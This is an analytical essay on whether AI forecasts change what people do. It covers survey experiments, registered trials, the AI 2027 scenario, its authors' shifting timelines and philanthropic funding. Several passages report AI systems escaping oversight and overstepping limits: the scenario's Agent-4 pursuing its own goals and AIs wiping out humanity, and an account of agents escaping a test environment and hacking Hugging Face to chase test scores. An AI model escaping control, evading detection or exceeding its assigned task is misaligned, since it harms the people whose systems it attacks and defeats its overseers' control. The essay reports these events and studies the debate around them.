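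Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer dates. The closest attempt is a Cornell University trial planned for June 2026 with 1,500 people (Bottan and Preuss, 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*). Some participants watch a video on how technology can replace workers, others watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group learns about an unrelated economic theorem. They then answer questions on jobs and policy and can opt in to training. The videos give no dates, and the registry entry lists no results.

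### Employers and managers

Forecasts could change employers' plans even if they don't change workers' plans. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested this in *Beliefs about Bots* by surveying German tax advisers, contacted through more than 80,000 email addresses. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they asked the advisers what share of the core tasks in four jobs could already be done by machines. A random three-quarters then saw some or all of their answers next to the very high estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

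| Job | Share of core tasks that current technology could do |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% |
| Tax adviser | 62% |
| Auditor | 57% |

Advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw the official figures raised their estimates, mostly for clerks and assistants and less for auditors and tax advisers like themselves. Their hiring and firing plans didn't change. The researchers also matched respondents to records from Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies respondents posted.

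Advisers did change other expectations. They predicted higher revenue and profits but hardly any extra wage growth, and more of them planned to train staff and adopt AI. The researchers' explanation is that a fee schedule largely fixes prices in German tax advice, so a firm gains from automation by having each clerk serve more clients. German firms have also struggled for years to find clerks, so an employer who learns that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks has little reason to dismiss any. Mousa makes a similar argument about radiologists, whose work grew as imaging got faster.

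These figures describe what machines can do now rather than forecast what they will do, but Brüll and colleagues did test an assumption behind many job forecasts, that employers will cut staff once they realise how much AI can do. Employers in this profession didn't cut staff over the period studied.

A newer experiment, reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026), found a larger response. In November 2025, about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched one of three two-minute videos. One covered evidence that AI displaces workers, another evidence that it makes them more productive, and the control video gave general facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already optimistic. The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt or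 promote AI by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three of those who watched it scored below the control group's average. It also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations.

Tax advisers became more open to AI after learning how much of the work it could do, whereas managers became less open after learning that it might replace people. One plausible reason is that many tax advisers own their firms and keep the extra profit, while a middle manager may see AI as a threat to her team or herself. The messages also differed, as the advisers saw the percentage of tasks AI could do and the managers watched a video about lost jobs.

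Responses like the managers' could make a job forecast partly self-defeating and partly self-fulfilling. Warnings of displacement could delay it by slowing the adoption of AI, but they could also cause some of the predicted job losses by making managers hire fewer people. However, the managers stated their intentions minutes after watching a video, and nobody has checked what they did afterwards. Brüll and colleagues did check later hiring in their own experiment and found no change.

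### AI experts and local officials

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that reading a short passage barely changed respondents' beliefs about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly AI researchers, and got 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. The passage came from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI.

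With about 28 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between passages only if it was very large, about 0.75 standard deviations. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is a more sensitive test, and it suggests that none of the passages converted many experts. That isn't surprising, because a few paragraphs would have had to change several related beliefs at once. Experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always switch AI off.

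Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Among all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining such concepts. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that reading makes people worry.

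Events seem to have changed opinion more than any of these texts did. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

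An 18-point rise is far too large to be sampling error, and it is about three times the largest effect consistent with Menon and Zhang's null result on an evenly split question. But Hatz and colleagues compared two years rather than randomly assigned groups, so the rise combines the effects of ChatGPT, the news coverage of it, warnings from scientists and everything else that happened in those twelve months. They say they can't rule out other influences. Forecasts about AI multiplied in the same period, so some of the rise may be due to them.

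*This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) found a strong and lasting fall in Swiss teenagers' searches for apprenticeship vacancies after ChatGPT launched. The size of the fall differed between occupations. These were real searches by people choosing a career, but it is hard to say how many of the teenagers were reacting to the chatbot itself and how many to predictions about it.

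Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who used AI at work put their risk of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate about three percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. The researchers think workers learn what AI can do by watching it do their work. Fear of losing their jobs may also lead workers to use AI more to keep up, but the researchers' explanation fits what the Toronto computing students said about their assignments.

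### A Dutch experiment that changed what pupils studied

The Dutch experiment gave teenagers information about job prospects in general. In *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026) followed 28,186 pupils aged 13 to 16 at 243 pre-vocational schools. The pupils used a career guidance program that tested their skills and personality and picked 20 occupations that might suit them from a list of 353. Each pupil chose the five they liked best, guessed the job opportunities and hourly wages in each, and ranked the five.

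Pupils at randomly chosen schools then saw the real job opportunities for their five occupations, and at some of these schools they also saw the wages. All pupils watched a general video about the Dutch economy before guessing and ranking again. Their first guesses had tended to be too optimistic, especially about the occupations they liked most. The information corrected some of these errors and made pupils more likely to switch their favourite to an occupation with better prospects.

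The researchers then used up to seven years of government records to see what the pupils went on to study. Those who had seen the information enrolled in programmes with job opportunities up to 2.4% better and hourly wages up to 1.4% higher than the control group's. About half of the pupils in these records had graduated by the end. Among them, job opportunities were up to 3.1% better, while the 1% difference in wages was not statistically significant. Most of the change came from pupils choosing different programmes within the same broad sector.

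These effects are small, but they came from a single school exercise and lasted until graduation. Each Dutch pupil read about five jobs she had just picked herself, shortly before she had to decide on a programme, whereas Menon and Zhang told everyone in a group the same thing about a wide range of professions. The pupil also had alternatives, because another of her five jobs might well have better prospects than her favourite. Someone who reads that AI will replace software engineers, clerks, teachers and nurses learns nothing about which job to choose instead.

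Earlier experiments support the idea that specific information has more effect. Researchers who gave students the average earnings for each field of study usually found small effects or none. De Koning and colleagues think that such averages are too coarse, because graduates in one field end up in many different jobs. They also cite an experiment in which receiving information about a programme made students more likely to enrol in it, whatever the information said. If AI forecasts have the same effect, a warning about a degree could attract a few students to it.

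The German tax advisers are a reason for caution, because they also saw figures about their own profession alongside their own guesses, and this didn't change whom they hired. Perhaps they had no hiring decision to make that month. No experiment has varied only the timing or only the personal detail, so we can't say how much each contributed. Sample size also explains part of the contrast, since with 28,186 pupils the Dutch researchers could detect small differences that an experiment on 2,440 people would miss. Pupils also have little reason to doubt a research institute's figures on job opportunities, whereas experts' forecasts about AI differ by decades.

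### Registered trials on AI and choice of study

Several research teams are now testing how information about AI affects people who are choosing what to study. The teams enter their plans in a public registry, usually before they start, which makes it harder to report only the outcomes that happened to change.

One of these trials has produced results. Gschwendt and Zöllner (2025), in *AI, Automation, and Continuous Learning in Career Choices*, planned to question 4,500 Swiss adolescents and got 7,372. In the published version, *Generative AI and Career Choices* (Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner, 2026), each participant chose three times between two invented occupations that differed in pay, further training, the share of tasks done with generative AI, and the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years. The teenagers generally disliked the idea of working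 with generative AI, girls more than boys. They welcomed more of it if the overall level stayed moderate and the risk of automation didn't rise, and further training made them more favourable.

Gschwendt and colleagues tested what teenagers would choose if they had to accept a forecast with a set time frame, the five-year risk for one occupation, as fact. Menon and Zhang tested whether people respond to such a forecast when they are free to disbelieve it. Gschwendt and colleagues say they aren't trying to predict real career choices, though most of their participants were making one at about that time.

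Five other teams have not yet posted results. Cullen et al. (2026) are inviting more than 100,000 young Danes to take part in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, and Chuan et al. (2026) plan to follow American undergraduates for ten years in *Adapting to AI*. *Career Choices under Incomplete Information* (Lorenz and Meyer, 2026) studies university students in Germany, and *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* (Huang, Mao and Shi, 2026) focuses on high school pupils in China. Backes-Gellner, Palffy and Theiler (2025) are working with a Swiss job board for apprenticeships on *Information intervention on „AI use in occupations“ and occupational interest*.

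| Trial | Expected participants | What some of them see | What the researchers will measure | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen et al. | Unknown share of those invited | A hopeful or gloomy account of AI and jobs, and the share of tasks AI can do in two fields they are considering | Beliefs, preferred field, and possibly real applications and enrolment | December 2026 |
| Chuan et al. | 3,000 | A ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, and a chatbot that discusses it | Intentions, then courses, majors, graduation and jobs | April 2036 |
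| Lorenz and Meyer | 1,000–3,000 | Demand for graduates in their field, and AI exposure of the job they want | Expected job and pay, then real job outcomes | January 2031 |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1,500 in 40 classrooms | How AI may affect tasks, jobs and majors | Intended major and expected prospects | December 2026 |
| Backes-Gellner and colleagues | 2,750–4,950 | Differing descriptions of an invented apprenticeship | Intention to apply, and whether they ask to learn more | December 2026 |

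The Danish trial most resembles the Dutch one because in both, participants see figures for two fields they are considering. For example, someone torn between gardening and economics might learn that gardening is less exposed to AI than she thought, and the researchers will check whether she then prefers it. If they also get access to application records, they can see whether she acts on that preference.

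Some of the trials may be too small to detect an effect as modest as the Dutch one. Chuan et al. expect about 1,500 students in each group and say the smallest effect they can detect is 0.072 standard deviations. By the formula above, 0.072 is the smallest difference that would be statistically significant, and a true effect of that size would reach significance only half the time. The trial would have 80% power for an effect of about 0.10, unless students' earlier answers can be used to make the estimate more precise. If 10% of the control group change major, an effect of 0.10 would mean that about 13% of the students given the information do so.

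Huang and colleagues have a harder problem, because they assign whole classrooms. Classmates share teachers and friends, so their answers tend to be similar and each extra pupil adds less information. If the correlation between classmates' answers were 0.05, a modest figure invented for illustration, 1,500 pupils would provide only as much information as about 530 independent ones, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would rise from 0.14 to 0.24 standard deviations. According to the registry entry, the researchers haven't finished a formal power calculation. If they find no effect, that will be only weak evidence that AI information doesn't affect Chinese pupils.

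Of the five plans, only Lorenz and Meyer's mentions showing students a dated forecast. Students choose between invented job advertisements that differ in pay, job stability and exposure to AI over roughly the next ten years. As in the Swiss experiment, they have to take that exposure as given. The other plans mostly describe what AI can already do, or its possible effects in general terms. In *AI and Study Choice*, a German trial that Hertweck et al. (2026) plan to run with 15,000 pupils, an AI chatbot will give advice on what to study, but not on AI's effects on jobs.

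*Anticipating AI: Beliefs About Technological Progress and Learning Decisions* appears, judging by its title, to be the trial closest to this question. Fossett et al. (2026), a team that includes researchers at Johns Hopkins and Harvard Business School, planned to finish it by the end of September 2026. They are keeping the design secret so that participants don't learn the trial's purpose. If it varies how fast people expect AI to improve, it could be the first randomised test of whether those expectations change what people decide to learn.

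## The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a long, detailed story that the AI Futures Project published online on April 3, 2025. Its readers chose to read it, whereas the experiments on AI forecasts showed a paragraph or a short video to randomly chosen people. Nearly a million people visited the site within weeks, and the US vice president said he had read it. There is much less evidence that it changed what anyone did, and nobody has traced a law or an official decision to it.

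### The story and its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its next model takes about 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did. Its AIs gradually take over the research that produces the next AI, and by December 2027 the company has superintelligence.

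In AI 2027, an AI company catches one of its systems, Agent-4, pursuing its own goals, and a committee has to decide whether to keep relying on it. The scenario has an ending for each decision. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Life seems fine for most people in 2028 and 2029 while robots build factories that build more robots, but in 2030 the AIs wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to fix the problem and things turn out better. Headlines repeat the extinction outcome, but Lifland, a co-author, told AXRP that he puts the chance that an AI that took over would kill everyone below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

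Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their draft to make it more readable. Before publishing, the group ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo also had a good forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he had published a shorter scenario in which he foresaw training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

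Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the scenario their "best guess" and said they aimed for accuracy, though they admitted the task was impossible. The title used the single year they thought most likely for AGI, not their later medians. It made more sense when they started, since Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. That period covers nearly all of the writing. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. In November 2025 they added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

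The dates differ partly because a story leaves out events that are individually unlikely. A reader, Yitzi, wrote an alternative in which a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay everything into the 2030s. In its round-up of responses, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7³, or about 34%. At least one would therefore probably happen, but a writer who includes only likely events would leave out all three.

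The most disputed claim in the scenario is the speed of the last stage. AI 2027 estimates that human researchers without AI would need about a hundred years to get from the first superhuman coders to full superintelligence, and that AI doing the research would need about one. The blogger Steve Newman put the implied speed-up at 250 times and objected that the estimate ignores Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that if a share *s* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can't speed up by more than 1/*s*. To reach 250, AI would have to speed up at least 99.6% of the work.

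The AI 2027 team endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By that stage of the scenario, the AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, so no part of the job requires people. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold the AIs back. He thought that much better researchers might get 100 times more out of the same computers, because the typical employee of an AI company is perhaps 10 times worse at using them than the best one. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the differences between people, and no measurements so far come close to settling whether it is right.

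### Readers, listeners and headlines

The exposure figures come from the group itself. Besides the website's visitors, 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by the time of the round-up. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, made a video about the scenario and interviewed Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

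What those people came to believe is less clear. Lifland thinks many moved towards the view that powerful AI could arrive quickly, which was the authors' main point. But he also said that, because of the title, more people focused on the date than he had expected. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, opened his interview with Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times by saying that the forecast suggested "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The word "may" is accurate, but a listener would have come away with the year and little sense of how uncertain Kokotajlo was about it.

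Lifland was disappointed by how little good work the scenario prompted. The group had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but he found the entries less exciting than he had hoped. He said some people are now getting into AI safety because of AI 2027, though he gave no numbers, and that they probably understand the danger better than those who entered the field another way. Some of them would presumably have entered it anyway, since people who finish a long story about AI research were probably already interested.

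### What Vance said

Vice President JD Vance gave Douthat an interview in May 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the part about AI in *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter. Vance listed some things that worried him, including a world in which no bank account is secure, and then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," referring to Kokotajlo. He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

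Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the arms race. He asked whether China would carry on if the United States paused, and whether Americans would then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who care about AI safety disagreed about whether this was good news. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof that the scenario had failed completely to make the White House take a pause seriously. According to the critique, Vance had read the scenario only as a warning about losing to China. Mowshowitz was encouraged. He understood Vance to mean that he would pause if it were necessary and China did too, and called this an acceptable opening bid and a lot better than he would have expected.

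Mowshowitz's reading seems a little closer to what Vance said, since Vance treated loss of control as a possibility worth worrying about and left the question open. Vance asked what would happen if China didn't pause, but he didn't say that he would pause if it did.

Neither reading implies that Vance accepted the AI 2027 timeline. Earlier in the interview he said he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He compared AI to the cash machine, which didn't put bank tellers out of work, and thought that truck drivers would end up safer and better paid. Someone who believed AI 2027 would expect machines to outdo people at almost everything within about three years. The evidence shows that Vance had encountered the scenario, and perhaps that it made one danger more vivid to him, but he announced no decision.

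### Whether the story encourages a race

Some critics think AI 2027 does harm by helping to bring about the race it describes. The notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, list AI 2027 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as scenarios that one speaker says "hyperstition the race", meaning that they act as self-fulfilling prophecies. If officials in Washington conclude that superintelligence is about two years away and that whoever gets it first will dominate the world, speeding up is an obvious response. Officials in Beijing can read the same scenarios and may respond the same way.

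The AI 2027 scenario is meant to warn against racing to build superintelligence. In the race ending, the American company wins and everybody dies because nobody controls the AI it built. But the warning only works for readers who accept both that superintelligence is close and that its makers won't be able to control it. Someone who accepts the first claim and doubts the second has a strong reason to race. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* makes a similar point, that only readers already deeply invested in AI safety would see the loss of control as the most important part of the story.

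Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies' forecasts, makes a commercial version of the objection. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeats his earlier complaint that such texts are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near.

AI 2027 says in its foreword that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". That addresses intent, but a forecast can change what people do regardless of intent, as a traffic report does. A better defence is that the race was already under way. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and when Douthat mentioned the arms race to Vance, he was referring to reasons Vance had just given him. The scenario may have strengthened a view Vance already held, but his remarks can't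 show whether it did, or by how much.

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario describing what they think governments should do. They explicitly present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo explained the method, which he called "scenario scrutiny", on a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security. He said many plans prove unworkable when somebody works through step by step what carrying them out would involve.

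Plan A answers the objection better than the foreword did, because a reader frightened by the first story now has something to support other than faster AI development. But it depends on politicians worrying about the right risks. One reader commented on the launch post that the plan assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, although a typical presidential candidate still finds the idea of superintelligence absurd. Plan A also came 15 months after AI 2027, and many people have read only the first story.

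### Congress and official decisions

Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, and published his opening talk as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He told the senators that AI companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research and had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He asked that the government get far more information about what happens inside the companies, and that the companies spend less of their computing power on AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half.

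Kokotajlo's five-minute talk at the hearing doesn't mention AI 2027. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he spent much of the talk on the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had been working on AI since at least November 2025, when he and Mark Warner introduced their bill on layoffs. The scenario made Kokotajlo much better known and may have helped get him invited. But the New York Times had covered his break with OpenAI in 2024, and after the Hugging Face attack Congress would probably have wanted to hear from someone like him anyway.

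The talk also shows how quickly an official can be left with an outdated forecast. Six weeks later, Kokotajlo expected AI research to be automated in 2027.

The scenario's reception inspired a $30,000 grant from Astral Codex Ten. The grant is weak evidence of influence on outsiders, because the blog's writer co-wrote AI 2027. A government's interest in AI scenarios is not evidence of AI 2027's influence either. The British government published five scenarios of its own, set in 2030, in October 2023, before AI 2027 came out.

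The scenario's influence can be traced as far as a vice president's reading and a senator's hearing, but no law, regulation or official decision can be shown to follow from it. Marcus thinks the influence went much further, arguing that the White House takes its cues from podcasts whose hosts were enthusiastic about AI 2027, and that the United States has built its national AI policy on the idea that AGI is imminent. His evidence is that the government's talking points resemble the scenario's. However, company leaders were making the same claims before April 2025. AI 2027 cites the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as predicting AGI within five years, and officials could have got the idea from any of them.

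### Later dates, then earlier ones

For about nine months after AI 2027 came out, its authors' forecast dates moved later. The AI Futures Project has published a history of the two main forecasters' median dates for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
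| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland never gave even odds to AGI arriving in 2027, and his forecast and Kokotajlo's were three years apart when they published the scenario. Their forecasts later moved back, partly because progress was slower than Kokotajlo had expected and partly in response to critics. A reader named Peter Johnson had pointed out that one of the group's two forecasting models assumed such strong acceleration that, by his account, it would predict AGI within a few years even starting from "a sloth with an abacus". Another critic, titotal, then published a long critique of the models. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median back two years, giving corrections to the model as one of his reasons.

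Journalists compared the old mode with a new median. They also misread the group's new website, which by default showed dates based on Lifland's assumptions, and reported those dates as Kokotajlo's. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

The dates began to move earlier again in the spring. On April 2, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's date moved earlier by about as much. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete was now doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed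 Kokotajlo. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also began to base forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew how long a task an automated coder would need to complete.

The largest change came in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and on November 5 METR reported that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given this less than a 4%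 chance.

AI 2027 uses several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
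| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Alongside the forecast, the group called for an urgent pause.

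The methods agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic has said about itself. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. If OpenAI's figure is typical, the group has shifted its views too far based on evidence from one company. Mowshowitz thinks the direction is right but that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

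### Marcus, Krishnan and the cost of a missed date

Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus declared AI 2027 officially postponed. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, that the idea was "never grounded in a sound analysis of AI", and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

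According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt cheated. Marcus had been attacking the scenario since it came out, but if his account is right, Krishnan's anger is some of the better evidence that an official took the date seriously, because people don't usually feel cheated by a forecast they never believed. AI 2027 would also have lost some goodwill in the White House because of the mix-up between mode and median. The foreword had mentioned the later medians in a footnote, where they were easy to miss.

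If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, forecasters who gave it a modest chance of doing so should lose only a little credibility. For example, a reader might trust Kokotajlo and a sceptic equally at first. If Kokotajlo gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then, which is roughly what Lifland told AXRP he believed in early 2026, and the sceptic gives it 2%, they give 80% and 98% to its not arriving. If it doesn't arrive, the reader should divide her trust in that ratio, which lowers Kokotajlo's share from 50% to 45%. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *AI #194* with the 2016 election. Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Hillary Clinton, and if Clinton had won, Silver should have lost only a little credibility.

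The November update gave the same milestone a 35–65% probability, which made 2027 a stronger test of the group's forecasts. The group would keep between 26% and 40% of the reader's trust if the milestone doesn't arrive that year, and should gain nearly all of it if it does.

The 2025 delay in the forecast was a poor reason to dismiss its authors, and Marcus's agreement with Kokotajlo lasted less than a year. But the group's models deserve some distrust. The group soon decided that the original models' dates were too early, and within a year the replacement model proved badly wrong in the other direction. The group admits this second error and says it hasn't worked out the cause. Senators still invited Kokotajlo to testify ten months after the delay, so the damage to his standing was limited, at least in the Senate.

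### The story and events so far

In April 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch compared passages of the scenario with the news. Its forecasters had been the most cautious contributors to the timelines published with AI 2027, expecting superhuman coders in 2032. The table uses the comparisons from its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) and adds later events.

| Date in the story | What happens in the story | What happened |
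|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Training an AI to code also makes it a good hacker | In April 2026 Anthropic reported this about its Mythos Preview model |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading company | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but in February 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk |
| January 2027 | The company keeps its best model to itself | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, but announced it publicly |
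| January 2027 | The safety team finds that a model could escape, copy itself and evade detection | OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| March 2027 | The leading company starts using superhuman coders widely | Not due yet |
| May 2027 | The company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety | The government tried to blacklist a whole company over its safety limits, and a judge blocked it |

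AI 2027 matches real events most closely on hacking. In the scenario, AI learns to hack through general improvements in coding and reasoning, without being trained to break into systems. Anthropic's testers said Mythos gained the ability the same way, though this happened a few months later than in the scenario.

The escapes fit the scenario less well. In the story, people fear that a model would use its freedom to survive and pursue its own goals. Mother Jones describes the Hugging Face attack as AI models putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted. That is still a failure of control, and Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned task.

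The political parallels are looser still. In the story the government grows close to one company, but the real government publicly fell out with Anthropic, which had refused terms that OpenAI accepted. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right or how close they came. Its forecasters also chose which passages to compare, and with this many passages some would resemble the news by luck. The writer found the parallels "unnerving" but moved FutureSearch's date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

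Some parts of the scenario look wrong. FutureSearch noted that China, which has a major role in it, had done little in the first year that matched the story. Max Harms, an early critic, had said that several competing companies were more likely than one clear leader, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other. The authors had replied to Harms that even a small lead would matter a great deal once AI began to speed up its own development, but this claim hasn't yet been properly tested.

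AI 2027 also predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how people would react to AI hackers. At the end of 2025, the figure for computers and advancing technology was about 0.6%, so even 4% would be a large rise.

The group has bet small sums on some of its claims. Diego Basch will pay the group $100 if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2028 and collect $100 if they don't. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Judges, who may include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, will decide in April 2028. The group wins $800 or loses $100, so it should expect to profit if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in nine.

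## Philanthropists and investors who act on AI forecasts

The bets on AI 2027 and the grant that it inspired were small. Other donors have tied far more money to AI forecasts, and some put their forecasts in writing, so we can check whether the money followed them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety work in 2015 and expects to commit more than $1 billion to it in 2026. Forecasts helped make AI a priority there and are part of the reason for this year's increase. Another reason is that the organisation expects other donors to give much more soon, which has also led it to spend more on malaria.

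### A 10% chance within 20 years

Holden Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy when it made AI a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It might do so by taking over most paid work or by speeding up one important field of science, so it needn't meet most definitions of AGI. He was moderately confident in the 10% estimate, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

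Karnofsky also wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's areas, but with a lower priority. This comparison is close to the paired question that Graham and Coppock recommend, and he made it at the time of the decision instead of years later. The extra priority mostly meant more staff time. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that senior staff time was scarcer than money, that AI would get more of it that year than other areas, and that he would review this after about a year.

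The forecast affected his reasoning in two ways. First, he judged that the possible benefit was large enough to more than make up for the chance that it wouldn't matter within 20 years. Second, he had long suspected that safety research done in 2016 would be useless by the time transformative AI arrived, because the technology would have changed too much. That worry is weaker if transformative AI might be less than 20 years away.

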